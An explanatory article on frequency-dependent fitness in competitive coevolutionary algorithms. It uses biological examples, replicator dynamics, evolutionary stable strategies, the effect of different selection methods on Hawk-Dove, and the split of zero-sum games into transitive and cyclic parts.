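# Frequency-dependent fitness in competitive coevolution and its partly endogenous selection

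## What does it mean for fitness to depend on the population?

Competitive coevolution is a method in evolutionary computation, the branch of computer science that searches for good designs by imitating natural variation and selection. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm scores every candidate against a standard that its programmers wrote beforehand. In competitive coevolution, a candidate's score depends on its results in contests with other candidates, which are also evolving. For instance, a draughts-playing program earns its score by playing the other programs of its generation. Its score can drop from one generation to the next because its opponents have improved, even though the program itself has not changed.

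When this happens in nature, biologists call it frequency-dependent fitness, meaning that an individual's fitness changes with the mix of types in the population even if the individual stays the same.

### The loop and its score

An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of candidates, usually random ones, which may be strings of numbers, computer programs or the connection strengths of a neural network. A fitness function scores each candidate on its performance. In the selection step, the algorithm chooses parents, favouring those with high scores, and copies them to fill the next generation. Mutation makes small random changes to the copies, and recombination joins parts of two parents. The algorithm then scores the new generation and repeats the process.

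Selection rules vary in how they use scores. Under proportional selection, a candidate with double the score of another has double the chance of becoming a parent. Under truncation selection, only the top scorers reproduce, for example the best twenty of a hundred.

In biology, "fitness" usually means the number of offspring an organism can expect, so it summarises reproduction. An evolutionary algorithm instead computes a fitness score first and uses it to select which individuals reproduce, so someone has to write a fitness function.

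An ordinary fitness function scores each candidate independently of the others. *Codynamic Fitness Landscapes of Coevolutionary Minimal Substrates* (Richter, 2014) formalizes this by treating every possible candidate as a point x in a search space, to which the function assigns a fitness f(x). Two candidates at the same point have the same fitness, and neither one's fitness depends on the other's. If the task changes over time, the function becomes f(x, k), where k is the generation number, but fitness still depends only on the point and the generation.

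### Opponents that evolve

Coevolution lacks that property. An individual's score depends on the individuals that test it, which Richter calls evaluators, and the evaluators change from one generation to the next. Individuals score by outdoing their evaluators in competitive coevolution and by working well with partners in cooperative coevolution.

In the simplest arrangement, members of a single population play each other. Brandeis University's *Absolute or Relative Fitness* describes such a project using Tron, a game in which players steer across a grid, leave walls behind them and lose by crashing. In that project, an individual's fitness is its success relative to the rest of the current generation.

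Other systems keep two populations with opposed aims, such as predators and prey. *Creativity in Evolution* (Taylor, 2001) describes how Danny Hillis evolved sorting programs against lists of numbers, which scored when the programs failed to sort them. In Richter's version of the two-population loop, both populations evolve in step, and generation k + 1 of each is tested against evaluators from generation k of the other. Each population therefore adapts to opponents that are one generation out of date.

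Self-play is the narrowest form of one-population coevolution. A single agent trains against current or past copies of itself, so every improvement in the agent also improves its opponents.

How fitness depends on the population varies with whether individuals compete within one population or between two. In a single population, a type that spreads soon competes against copies of itself, so its success directly changes its score. When predators and prey form separate populations, predators never hunt each other, so a predator type's success changes its score indirectly, by affecting which prey survive.

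### When rarity pays and when it costs

Frequency-dependent selection can be negative or positive. *Negative Frequency-Dependent Selection Is Frequently Confounding* (Brisson, 2018) defines it as negative when a variant's fitness relative to the other variants rises as its share of the population falls. Rare types then spread at the expense of common ones, so several types can coexist. Under positive frequency dependence, a type does better as it becomes more common, and variation tends to disappear.

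The textbook example of negative frequency dependence is *Perissodus microlepis*, a fish in Lake Tanganyika that eats scales it tears off other fish. Some individuals have mouths that twist to the left and attack the right flank of their prey, while others have mouths that twist to the right and attack the left flank. In *Lessons From Lake Tanganyika’s Scale Eating Fish*, McKinnon retells the explanation that the biologist Michio Hori published in 1993. If most attacks come from the right, prey guard their right side, and the few fish that attack from the left eat well. As those fish multiply, the prey shift their attention and the advantage fades. Hori counted scars on prey and found that whichever form was rarer at the time bit prey successfully more often.

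Parts of this famous story are uncertain. Hori also reported that the population swung between mostly left-twisted and mostly right-twisted fish, but Palmer (2010), in *Scale-eating cichlids*, pointed out that only two of thirteen samples over eleven years came close to a statistically significant departure from fifty-fifty, so sampling error could account for the swings. The genetics of the twist are also unclear.

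Better evidence for the mechanism came in 2018, when researchers at the University of Basel put enclosures on the lake bed and stocked them with prey and with scale-eaters that were all left-twisted, all right-twisted or an even mixture, always in the same total numbers. After three days, the prey in the mixed enclosures had lost more scales. This shows that a scale-eater's success depends on which forms are hunting alongside it. McKinnon considers the result unequivocal support for the mechanism, but the experiment did not include a group with one form in the minority, so the claim that rarity itself is an advantage still depends on Hori's scar data.

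Warning colours show positive frequency dependence. *Heliconius* butterflies taste bad and signal this with vivid wing patterns. Predators have to learn each pattern by trying it, so the most common pattern protects its wearers best, as *Balanced polymorphisms and their divergence in a Heliconius butterfly* explains, and a butterfly with an unfamiliar pattern is more likely to be attacked. Selection favours whichever pattern is already common, so a different starting mix could have favoured another.

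Frequency-dependent fitness also depends on which group the frequency is measured against. *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms* (Falk, Webster and Rubenstein, 2026) discusses female damselflies that look like males, perhaps because the disguise spares them unwanted matings. If that hypothesis is right, the disguise works only while the mimics are few compared with the males, and the ratio of one female form to another hardly matters.

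Brisson warns that being rare is easily confused with being new, and the warning also applies to evolutionary algorithms. A host with a novel defence against a parasite does well because the parasite cannot overcome it, and a thousand such hosts arriving together would do just as well as one. Similarly, a novel opening in a board game wins until the opponents evolve a reply. In Brisson's strict terms, its later decline is selection in a changing environment. It still counts as frequency-dependent fitness in the broad sense, because the mix of opponents changed. Brisson also distinguishes a type's share of the population from its absolute numbers, but the two are seldom confused in evolutionary algorithms, where programmers usually hold the population size constant.

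### Limited places and shifting scores

In every evolutionary algorithm, candidates compete for a limited number of places in the next generation, so a mediocre candidate leaves many copies among bad rivals and few among good ones. This happens even with a fixed fitness function, so it does not make fitness frequency-dependent.

A hypothetical population of three contains A, B and either C or D. In one version, a fixed test gives A 10 points, B 8, C 2 and D 22, and the algorithm draws parents in proportion to score. In the other, the scores come from contests in which each individual plays the other two, earning 2 points for a win, 1 for a draw and none for a loss. A and B draw with each other. A beats C but loses to D, while B loses to C but beats D.

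| Third individual | Fixed test: scores of A and B | Fixed test: chance of being drawn, A and B | Contests: scores of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 10 and 8 | 50% and 40% | 3 and 1 |
| D | 10 and 8 | 25% and 20% | 1 and 3 |

On the fixed test, D's arrival halves A's and B's chances of selection, but A's chance stays exactly 1.25 times B's, and no newcomer could change that ratio. If the algorithm instead used truncation and kept the best two, D would displace B, but it still could not put B ahead of A.

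Swapping C for D in the contests reverses the order of A and B, although A and B are the same individuals in both rows and have the same result against each other. In a larger group, the order changes gradually as Ds replace Cs. If A and B play each other and ten more opponents, A scores 17 and B scores 5 when those ten are eight Cs and two Ds. With five of each, both score 11. With two Cs and eight Ds, A scores 5 and B scores 17.

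So fitness is frequency-dependent only if the ratio or order of the scores of two individuals, A and B, can change with the makeup of the population around them. Ranking is a borderline case. Some algorithms convert scores into ranks before choosing parents, so a newcomer that scores between A and B widens the gap between them from one rank to two. This changes how strongly A outbreeds B, but it cannot change which of them ranks higher, and their underlying scores stay the same.

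"Relative fitness" can mean two things. In population genetics, it is a type's fitness divided by a reference value shared by all types, such as the population average, which leaves the ratios between types unchanged. Jin and Tsang (2005), in *Relative fitness and absolute fitness for co-evolutionary systems*, use it for an assessment that changes with the coevolving populations. Only the second meaning implies frequency dependence.

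### Subjective and objective fitness

Richter distinguishes subjective fitness, the score against current opponents, from objective fitness, the score on the task the designer cares about, measured independently of those opponents. Selection in a coevolutionary algorithm acts on subjective fitness, and the designer hopes this will also raise objective fitness.

A toy model by Richard Watson and Jordan Pollack, the number game, makes the gap easy to see. Each individual is just a number, and bigger is better, so its objective fitness is the number itself. The algorithm never sees that value directly. It draws a sample of μ opponents from the other population and computes

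subjective fitness of x = (number of sampled opponents smaller than x) ÷ μ

Suppose two individuals have fixed objective values of 0.6 and 0.4. If their opponents are all at 0.5, their subjective scores are 1 and 0, a far wider gap than the objective one. Against opponents at 0.9 both score 0, and against opponents at 0.1 both score 1, so in these cases selection favors neither. The better number never scores lower as long as both face the same opponents, so the population has a much milder effect in the number game than in the contests of A and B. However, Richter draws a fresh random sample of opponents for each individual, and with small samples 0.4 will sometimes outscore 0.6 by chance.

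Subjective and objective fitness agree if the opponents are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the sample is large, because the fraction of opponents below x is then x. Richter tried a sample of 100 from an evenly spread population of 400, using somewhat more elaborate objective functions, and the subjective curve resembled the objective one. In an actual run the two will almost certainly differ, because samples are usually small and nothing keeps an evolving population evenly spread.

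Objective fitness is easy to define for numbers but hard to define for most things people want to evolve. Richter allows that one could in principle obtain it by combining all possible interactions. For Tron, that would mean playing against every program anyone could write, most of them hopeless, and deciding how much a win over a hopeless program should count. The Brandeis project instead used indicators it described as inconclusive: game length, on the theory that knowledgeable players survive longer, and results against a human or one fixed program. Jin and Tsang, who worked on bargaining and the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, used relative fitness to drive evolution and absolute fitness to monitor the populations.

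### What the designer sets and what the population supplies

Biologists use the Red Queen, who tells Alice in *Through the Looking-Glass* that it takes all the running you can do to keep in the same place, as an image for a contest in which every side must keep adapting just to hold its standing. The evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen introduced the idea in 1973 to explain why the risk of extinction within a group of organisms seemed not to fall with age. He proposed that other species could keep a species' surroundings changing even if the physical environment stayed the same. Occam's Typewriter's *The Original Red Queen’s Hypothesis* (2010) traces how the idea later moved from the fossil record into evolutionary genetics and changed its meaning. Biologists dispute how often nature works like this. In *Reining in the Red Queen*, Vermeij and Roopnarine (2013) found continuous adaptation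 by all parties in only a very small minority of the outcomes of a three-species game.

A coevolutionary algorithm uses that self-driven change deliberately. De Jong and Pollack write in *Learning the Ideal Evaluation Function* that this approach is attractive because it "takes the human out of the loop", since interactions between individuals build the evaluation that a person would otherwise have to design.

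Selection in competitive coevolution is only partly endogenous. In the contests of A, B, C and D, the designer chose the game, the 2 points for a win, the rule that everyone plays everyone, and the three places. The rules of the game also determined that A beats C and loses to D. But once C and D reproduce according to their own scores, the designer no longer chooses which of them A and B will face, and this affects whether A's traits or B's leave more copies. For any system of this kind, one therefore has to distinguish the parts of selection that the designer sets from those that the population supplies.

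## How does scoring against evolving opponents turn a fixed rule into a moving target?

Evolutionary game theory, which applies the mathematics of games to populations, has a small model that keeps the designer's part of selection apart from the population's. It starts from a fixed list of types. Type i makes up a share xᵢ of the population, and the shares add up to 1. A payoff matrix A records how each type does against each other type, so Aᵢⱼ is the score of i in a match with j. If everyone plays everyone, the fitness of type i is its average score, weighted by how common each opponent is:

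fᵢ(x) = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ xⱼ

The designer sets the payoff matrix A by choosing the game and the points, and A stays the same for the whole run. Reproduction changes x, the mix of types in the population, and so changes every type's fitness.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) traces this reasoning, which is older than evolutionary algorithms, to R. A. Fisher. In 1930 he asked why many species have about as many males as females even where most males never mate. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so when males are scarce, the average male has more offspring than the average female, and parents of sons have more grandchildren. When females are scarce, parents of daughters have the advantage, so the ratio settles near one to one.

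### From scores to shares

The replicator equation turns fitness into next generation's shares. Writing f̄ for the mean fitness of the population, Σᵢ xᵢ fᵢ, the version with separate generations is

next xᵢ = xᵢ × fᵢ(x) ÷ f̄(x)

A type that scores 10% above the mean increases its share by 10%. This is proportional selection in an infinitely large population without mutation. It needs scores that are never negative, so programmers add a constant to every score in games that have negative payoffs. If the changes are small, a continuous version approximates it:

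dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ × (fᵢ(x) − f̄(x))

Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced these dynamics in 1978. Some versions divide the right-hand side by f̄, which changes how fast a single population moves but not the path it takes.

Rock-paper-scissors illustrates the equation. Suppose a win earns 1 point, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0, and the population starts with 50% rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors. Rock ties with the 50% that are rock, loses to the 30% that are paper and beats the 20% that are scissors, so its fitness is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.45. Paper scores 0.65 and scissors 0.40. The mean fitness is 0.5, so rock's next share is 0.5 × 0.45 ÷ 0.5 = 0.45, while paper rises to 0.39 and scissors falls to 0.16.

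| Generation | Share of rock, paper, scissors | Fitness of rock, paper, scissors | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500, 0.300, 0.200 | 0.450, 0.650, 0.400 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.450, 0.390, 0.160 | 0.385, 0.645, 0.470 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.347, 0.503, 0.150 | 0.324, 0.598, 0.578 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.224, 0.602, 0.174 | 0.286, 0.525, 0.689 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.128, 0.632, 0.240 | 0.304, 0.444, 0.752 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.078, 0.562, 0.360 | 0.399, 0.359, 0.742 | 0.5 |
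| 6 | 0.062, 0.403, 0.535 | 0.566, 0.264, 0.670 | 0.5 |

Scissors plays exactly as before in generation 1, but its score rises from 0.40 to 0.47 because it meets more paper. Paper becomes the most common type in generation 2, which gives scissors more opponents it can beat. Scissors has the highest fitness from generation 3 and the largest share of the population by generation 6. One generation later, rock scores highest, although it makes up only 7% of the population by then.

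Mean fitness stays at 0.5 throughout, whether or not some other quantity rises, because every match divides one point between two players. The mean is also constant in any other game with a fixed total score when a single population plays itself. If every draughts program in a population became far stronger overnight, the average score would still be 0.5, so a programmer who watched only that average could not tell progress from cycling through the same strategies.

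In continuous time, the three shares would cycle forever along a closed loop. Any opponent gives 1 point to one type, 0.5 to another and 0 to the third, so the three fitnesses always add up to 1.5. Mean fitness f̄ is always 0.5, so the growth rates fᵢ − f̄ add up to 1.5 − 3 × 0.5 = 0, and the product of the three shares stays constant. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) likewise finds closed orbits around the point where each type has a third of the population, provided the population is infinite and the game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss.

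With separate generations, the cycle does not return to its starting point. Each generation multiplies each type's share by its own 2f, so the product of the shares is multiplied by all three values of 2f. These are positive and average 1, so their product is below 1 unless they are all equal. In the table, the product of the shares falls from 0.030 to 0.013. The swings therefore widen, and each type comes closer to dying out each time it becomes rare. Adding a constant to all the scores makes the steps smaller and the widening slower. *Multiplicative weights in monotropic games* (2014) relates the replicator equation to a learning method in which a player repeatedly raises the probability of choices that have scored well. The discrete version of this method has a similar setting, the learning rate, which controls how far the probabilities move each round.

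### Equilibria and whether selection reaches them

Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. A strategy may be mixed, such as playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. In the population model, this mixed strategy can also represent a population in which a third of the individuals always play rock, a third paper and a third scissors.

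A Nash equilibrium allows deviations that cost nothing, and these could spread by chance. John Maynard Smith and George Price therefore proposed a stricter idea in 1973, the evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS. Write E(a, b) for the expected score of strategy a against strategy b. Then s is an ESS if, for every other strategy m, either

- E(s, s) > E(m, s), or
- E(s, s) = E(m, s) and E(s, m) > E(m, m).

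Under the first condition, m does worse than s against a population of s. Under the second, m does equally well there, but s does better against m than m does against itself, so m falls behind once it is common enough to meet itself. Every ESS is a Nash equilibrium, but rock-paper-scissors has a Nash equilibrium and no ESS. Its equilibrium is the even mixture, against which every strategy scores 0.5, so no player gains by switching. But the mixture scores 0.5 against rock, the same as rock scores against itself, so the second condition fails.

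Hawk-Dove, the game that Maynard Smith and Price analysed, does have an ESS. Two animals compete for a resource. Hawks fight until one is injured, doves retreat from hawks, and two doves settle the matter without injury. Ficici and Pollack, in *Effects of Finite Populations on Evolutionary Stable Strategies*, use these payoffs:

| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −25 | 50 |
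| Dove | 0 | 15 |

If p is the share of hawks, a hawk scores 50 − 75p on average and a dove scores 15 − 15p. The two averages are equal at p = 7/12, or about 58% hawks. Hawks score higher and spread when their share is below this, and doves do when it is above. Suppose selection is proportional to score, with 26 added to every score to keep it positive. A population that starts at 50% hawks then moves to 53%, 56% and 57% before settling at the equilibrium.

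A population will not necessarily reach an equilibrium that exists in the payoff matrix. *Evolutionary game dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) surveys many evolutionary game models and concludes that equilibrium analysis alone cannot always account for long-run behaviour. Rock-paper-scissors is one example, and Hawk-Dove is another under some selection rules.

### The selection rule changes the outcome

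Ficici, Melnik and Pollack (2005), in *A game-theoretic and dynamical-systems analysis of selection methods in coevolution*, kept the payoffs but replaced proportional selection with other methods common in evolutionary algorithms. They studied simple games whose stable equilibrium is a mixture of types, as in Hawk-Dove. Only Boltzmann selection reached the mixture, and only when selection was weak enough. Under truncation, linear ranking, tournaments and two methods from evolution strategies, (μ, λ) and (μ + λ), populations cycled, behaved chaotically or settled at points with no justification in game theory. Ficici and Pollack add, from an earlier paper with Melnik in 2000, that truncation alone can drive Hawk-Dove to all hawks, into cycles or into chaos, depending on how much of the population it replaces.

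The methods differ in how they convert scores into offspring:

- Truncation, in this version, removes the worst-scoring fraction of the population and replaces it with copies of an equally large fraction from the top.
- Linear ranking here gives the better type a weight of 2 and the other a weight of 1.
- A best-of-group tournament draws a few individuals at random and lets the best one reproduce.
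- In (μ, λ) selection, μ parents produce λ offspring, and the best μ offspring become the next parents.
- Boltzmann selection, in its usual form, weights each type by exp(βf), where a larger β means stronger selection.

Tiňo, Chong and Yao (2012), in *Complex Co-Evolutionary Dynamics*, restate several of these update rules as formulas. Applying the rules to the Hawk-Dove payoffs above, always from 50% hawks, gives these sequences:

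| Method | Setting | Share of hawks in successive generations |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 26 added to scores | 0.50, 0.53, 0.56, 0.57, approaching 0.583 |
| Boltzmann | β = 0.05 | 0.50, 0.56, 0.58, approaching 0.583 |
| Boltzmann | β = 0.2 | 0.50, 0.73, 0.32, 0.92, 0.17 |
| Truncation | worst tenth replaced | 0.50, 0.60, 0.50, 0.60 |
| Truncation | worst half replaced | 0.50, 1, 1 |
| Linear ranking | weights 2 and 1 | 0.50, 0.67, 0.50, 0.67 |
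| Tournament | groups of two | 0.50, 0.75, 0.56, 0.81, 0.65, 0.43 |
| (μ, λ) | three offspring per parent | 0.50, 1, 1 |

Truncation, ranking, tournaments and (μ, λ) selection use only the order of the scores. When the share of hawks is just below equilibrium, hawks score slightly better than doves, but these methods reward them as much as if they scored far better. The population overshoots the equilibrium, doves then score slightly better, and the same thing happens in reverse. Truncation of the worst half is the extreme case. If hawks make up between 50% and 58% of the population, they outscore doves and fill the whole top half, so the next generation is all hawks. Ficici and Pollack point out that this would happen even in an infinite population.

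Proportional selection responds to the size of the gap, which shrinks as the population nears equilibrium. With these payoffs, it removes about 45% of a small deviation each generation. Boltzmann selection also responds to the gap but magnifies it exponentially. By a standard stability calculation, even a tiny deviation grows in this game once β exceeds about 0.14.

Ranking affects only how strongly the better type outbreeds the other, but in Hawk-Dove that determines whether the population settles. The designer therefore contributes a selection method as well as a payoff matrix. Two programmers who use the same game and payoffs can get different populations because one chose tournament selection and the other proportional selection.

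Tiňo and colleagues cast doubt on the simulated chaos, which is part of the evidence. Computer rounding introduces a small error at every step of a simulated path. In some chaotic systems this is harmless because some exact path always stays close to the simulated one. Tiňo and colleagues prove that (μ, λ), truncation, tournament and ranking selection lack this property in two-type games with a mixed equilibrium. A population exactly at the equilibrium stays there, but one even slightly away from it jumps by a definite amount. A simulated path can therefore stay at the equilibrium for a while and then leave it, which no exact path can do.

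They concede that their proof relies on paths that land exactly on the equilibrium, and such paths may be rare. In any case, their result concerns how far to trust long simulated trajectories, while the overshooting follows directly from the update rules, without simulation.

### Two populations chasing each other

When two populations play each other, a type never meets its own kind, yet its fitness still moves. The simplest example is matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. One player, the matcher, wins if the coins agree, and the other, the mismatcher, wins if they differ. Let x be the share of matchers showing heads and y the share of mismatchers showing heads. With 1 point for a win and none for a loss, the replicator equations become

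dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2y − 1)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − 2x)

Heads spreads among the matchers whenever most mismatchers show heads, regardless of how many matchers already do. Heads spreads among the mismatchers whenever most matchers show tails.

Suppose 70% of each population shows heads. The matchers win 58% of the games, and heads spreads further among them. Tails spreads among the mismatchers, because those who show it do better than those who show heads. Once most mismatchers show tails, matchers also do better with tails, and once most matchers have switched, mismatchers do better with heads again. The matchers repeat the mismatchers' movements a quarter of a cycle late, and the mismatchers do the opposite of the matchers with the same delay.

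The populations circle the equilibrium, half heads on both sides, without settling into it or drifting away, because the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) never changes, where x and y are the two populations' shares of heads. Starting from 70% heads in both, the product stays at 0.0441, which keeps each share between about 23% and 77%. *A stochastic variant of replicator dynamics in zero-sum games* (2023) shows more generally that if a zero-sum game has an equilibrium that uses every type, the orbits keep a constant cross entropy, a measure of how far the population is from that equilibrium. Without such an equilibrium, the population moves towards a state in which some types have vanished.

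Each population's average score can now change, but the two averages always add up to 1. A rise in the matchers' average means only that they are doing better against their current opponents.

Similar behaviour appears in many learning rules for zero-sum games. Fiez, Sim and colleagues (2021), in *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games*, explain it with Henri Poincaré's theorem that if the dynamics preserve volume and every path stays within bounds, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. When they varied the payoffs on a fixed schedule without moving the equilibrium, the paths still returned. The average of the path over time converges to the equilibrium when the payoffs are constant, but may not when they vary.

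Updating in separate rounds again pushes the players' strategies outwards. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) proves that they move to the extremes in every non-trivial two-player zero-sum game when players respond to randomly sampled moves using a learning rule closely related to the replicator equation. The strategies' average over time still approaches equilibrium, so someone looking only at the average would think the players had settled down.

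### What the model leaves out

The model never adds new types, and a type whose share reaches zero cannot return. In a real run, mutation keeps adding types, each with its own row and column in the matrix. In a draughts experiment, these new types are programs, most of which the designer has never seen.

Mutation can also destroy an equilibrium that a population has already found. Benford and Lehre (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for the Retention of Strict Nash Equilibria by Coevolutionary Algorithms*, study two finite populations and ask whether a given proportion of them will stay at an equilibrium for a time that grows exponentially with population size. They derive limits on mutation strength that depend on the selection method. Too little mutation, however, slows the search for anything better. Their guarantees cover strict equilibria, where any deviation lowers the deviating player's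 payoff, but the mixed equilibria of Hawk-Dove, rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies are not strict.

Adding up pairwise scores also makes fitness a linear function of each type's share of the population. With two types, the fitness lines cross at most once, so at most one mixture gives both types equal fitness. In *Frequency-dependent fitness induces multistability in coevolutionary dynamics*, Arnoldt, Timme and Grosskinsky (2012) make the lines curve by letting each type's fitness rise as it becomes more common, then fall as crowding sets in. In one simulation of 1,000 individuals, the population switched at random between three fairly stable states, in which one type made up none, about 20% or all of it.

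Finite populations raise a more basic doubt, because offspring come in whole numbers and chance affects who reproduces. David Fogel and colleagues started finite Hawk-Dove populations at the ESS, saw them leave it, and concluded that evolutionary game theory loses its predictive power in finite populations. Ficici and Pollack replied that part of this evidence came from discarding the worst half of the population, which destroys the equilibrium at any population size. The other experiments used proportional selection but did not let individuals play themselves. With the payoffs above, leaving out self-play raises the equilibrium number of hawks by two-thirds of a hawk at any population size. That is just over one percentage point in a population of 60 and hardly anything in one of 6,000.

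Ficici and Pollack then ran their own test with proportional selection and self-play, using populations of 60 to 900, with 100 runs of 2,000 generations for each size. The model predicted 58.3% hawks, and the average was 57.8% in the smallest populations and 58.3% in the largest. The smallest populations fell slightly short because a population with too few hawks takes longer to recover than one with too many. Individual runs fluctuated much more than these averages suggest, and given unlimited time every such population would end up all hawks or all doves by chance. A sampling method that gives each individual its expected number of offspring, rounded up or down, removed most of the fluctuation. On this evidence, the model predicts finite populations fairly well in a game with two types, given a suitable selection method. Ficici and Pollack leave open what happens when there are nearly as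 many strategies as individuals, which is closer to a typical coevolutionary run.

Real matches are also noisy, and few algorithms can play all of them. In generation 1 of the rock-paper-scissors example, scissors has a fitness of 0.47 and rock 0.385. If each individual played only ten randomly drawn opponents, a rock would still outscore a scissors about a quarter of the time. The effect of noise also depends on the selection rule. In one experiment, Fogel and colleagues gave the winner of a fight between hawks 50 points and the loser −100, instead of giving both the average of −25. Under truncation, populations of 60 and 600 fluctuated erratically, while a population of 6,000 went to all hawks. Ficici and Pollack suspect that individuals in the largest population played so many matches that their luck evened out, leaving the same tiny but consistent difference between hawks and doves that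 truncation exaggerates in the noiseless game.

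## When does relative scoring still maximise something the designer could name?

In the number game, a bigger number never does worse than a smaller one against any given set of opponents. In the contests of A, B, C and D, B moved ahead of A when the opponents changed. Both systems use relative scoring, but a designer can say beforehand what selection will increase only in the number game. The payoff matrix determines which case applies, and there are ways to test it.

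### Games with a scale of strength

Let φ(v, w) be the score of agent v against agent w in a symmetric zero-sum game, so that φ(w, v) = −φ(v, w). The chance of winning minus 50% is one such score. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, call a game transitive if every agent has a rating f such that

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

In such a game, v outscores u by f(v) − f(u) against any mix of opponents, because the opponents' ratings cancel out. Changing the population shifts everyone's score by the same amount, so selection always favours a higher f.

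Monotonic games are slightly more general. The score is some increasing function of the rating difference, as in the Elo system for chess. The better agent still scores at least as well against any opponents, but the size of its advantage depends on the opponents. Against opponents rated 1000, players rated 1800 and 2000 should win 99.0% and 99.7% of their games, so selection barely favours the stronger player. Against opponents rated 1900, they should win 36% and 64%. Opponents that improve along with the agents are therefore useful, which is why Balduzzi and colleagues consider self-play well suited to monotonic games.

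At the other extreme, a game is cyclic if every agent's average score against all agents is zero, so its wins exactly offset its losses. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example.

### Splitting a game into two parts

Few games are purely transitive or purely cyclic, but every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows how to split a payoff matrix into these two parts. Each agent's rating is its average score against all agents, including a zero against itself. The differences between ratings form the transitive part, and the remainder is the cyclic part.

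They also report a real three-way cycle among Go programs. Two were versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo, one with a value network, which estimates who is winning, and one with a policy network, which suggests moves. The third was Zen. Value beat Policy in 70% of games, Policy beat Zen in 100%, and Zen beat Value in 60%. Subtracting 50 percentage points from each win rate gives average scores of +3.3 for Value, +10 for Policy and −13.3 for Zen.

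| Match | Win rate minus 50 points | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value against Policy | +20 | −6.7 | +26.7 |
| Policy against Zen | +50 | +23.3 | +26.7 |
| Zen against Value | +10 | −16.7 | +26.7 |

The cyclic part is a game of rock-paper-scissors with a margin of 26.7 points. It outweighs the ratings in two of the three matches, so the ratings predict the wrong winner in both. Elo ratings also gave the wrong winner in those two matches. Balduzzi and colleagues predicted all three winners correctly once they gave each program two extra numbers to capture cyclic relations.

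The rating gap between two programs is the part of their fitness gap that stays the same when the population changes. Policy's rating is 23.3 points above Zen's. In a population of nearly all Zen, Policy's fitness is 50 points above Zen's, but in a population of nearly all Value, it is 30 points below. Under the continuous replicator equation, the three programs' shares would cycle around a mix of 5/8 Value, 1/8 Policy and 1/4 Zen. Policy has the highest rating but the smallest share of that mix, so selection does not maximise the rating.

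The ratings depend on which agents are counted and how many times. If the table includes three copies of Value instead of one, the ratings become +2 for Value, −2 for Policy and −4 for Zen, and Value ranks first although no result has changed. In a transitive game, extra copies would shift all ratings equally and leave the order unchanged. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), which applies the split to preferences between language models' answers, proves that the split is unique, but only once each agent has been assigned a weight.

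A cyclic remainder does not prove that a cycle exists, either. Suppose A always beats B and C, and B always beats C. The ratings are +33.3, 0 and −33.3, which imply that A beats C by 66.7 points, although the maximum margin is 50. The recipe counts the 16.7-point discrepancy as cyclic, even though the game has a perfect ranking. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real games often have a clear order of strength that rating differences fail to reproduce. A designer should therefore look for actual reversals.

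Even when competitors can be consistently ranked by who beats whom, their order of fitness can change with the population. If A beats both B and C 51% of the time while B always beats C, then B outscores A in a population full of C. B therefore spreads first, and A takes over only later.

Cycles can take many more independent forms in larger groups. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) gives the number of independent cyclic dimensions among m players as (m − 1)(m − 2)/2. A hundred players have 4,950 pairings, each adding one dimension. Ratings can account for 99 of these dimensions, and the other 4,851 are cyclic. Two separate populations, such as hosts and parasites, need a different formula because the sides play different roles. *Consensus Multiplicative Weights Update* (2021) extends the transitive part to such games as a sum φ(x) + λ(y), where x is one side's strategy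 and y the other's. Each opponent then adds the same amount to the score of every strategy it faces. In matching pennies the transitive part is a constant, so it favours neither heads nor tails.

### Selection in the disc game

The disc game shows why selection in a cyclic game keeps moving. Each agent is a point with two coordinates, and

φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

An agent beats opponents that lie up to half a turn anticlockwise from it around the centre, and loses to those up to half a turn clockwise. Agents at three evenly spaced points therefore beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. The formula implies that an agent's average score against a population equals its score against the population's mean point. The best position is a quarter turn clockwise from that mean. As agents there multiply, they pull the mean clockwise, which moves the best position clockwise too.

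*Disc Game Dynamics* (Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues, 2025) shows that essentially every symmetric zero-sum game is a combination of disc games, once each agent has suitable coordinates. In these coordinates, the continuous replicator equation describes coupled oscillators, so the closed orbits in rock-paper-scissors can be pictured as the motion of weights joined by springs. The conversion is exact if a finite number of discs reproduces the game, and approximate otherwise.

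Transitive games fit the same formula. An agent with rating f gets the coordinates (f, 1), so the formula gives f(v) − f(w). All the points lie on a line to one side of the centre, the agent at one end beats everyone else, and the population moves towards that end and stays there. If the points surround the centre, the population never settles. *On the Limitations of Elo* proves that a single disc game is always either fully transitive or fully cyclic, so a game that mixes the two needs more than one disc.

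### Where real games are cyclic

Long cycles exist in almost any game with enough moves. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) prove this in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* by having players use their early moves to signal which strategy they are following. Both players then look up the pair of strategies in a prearranged table, and the designated loser loses on purpose. Any pattern of results can occur among such strategies, including one very long cycle. Tic-tac-toe has room for 47 such strategies, and Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

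Strategies that lose on purpose are weak, however. Czarnecki and colleagues therefore propose that games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, with strength as the vertical axis and the amount of cycling as the width. The shape is narrow at the bottom, where strategies lose to nearly all others, wide at middling skill, and narrow again near perfect play.

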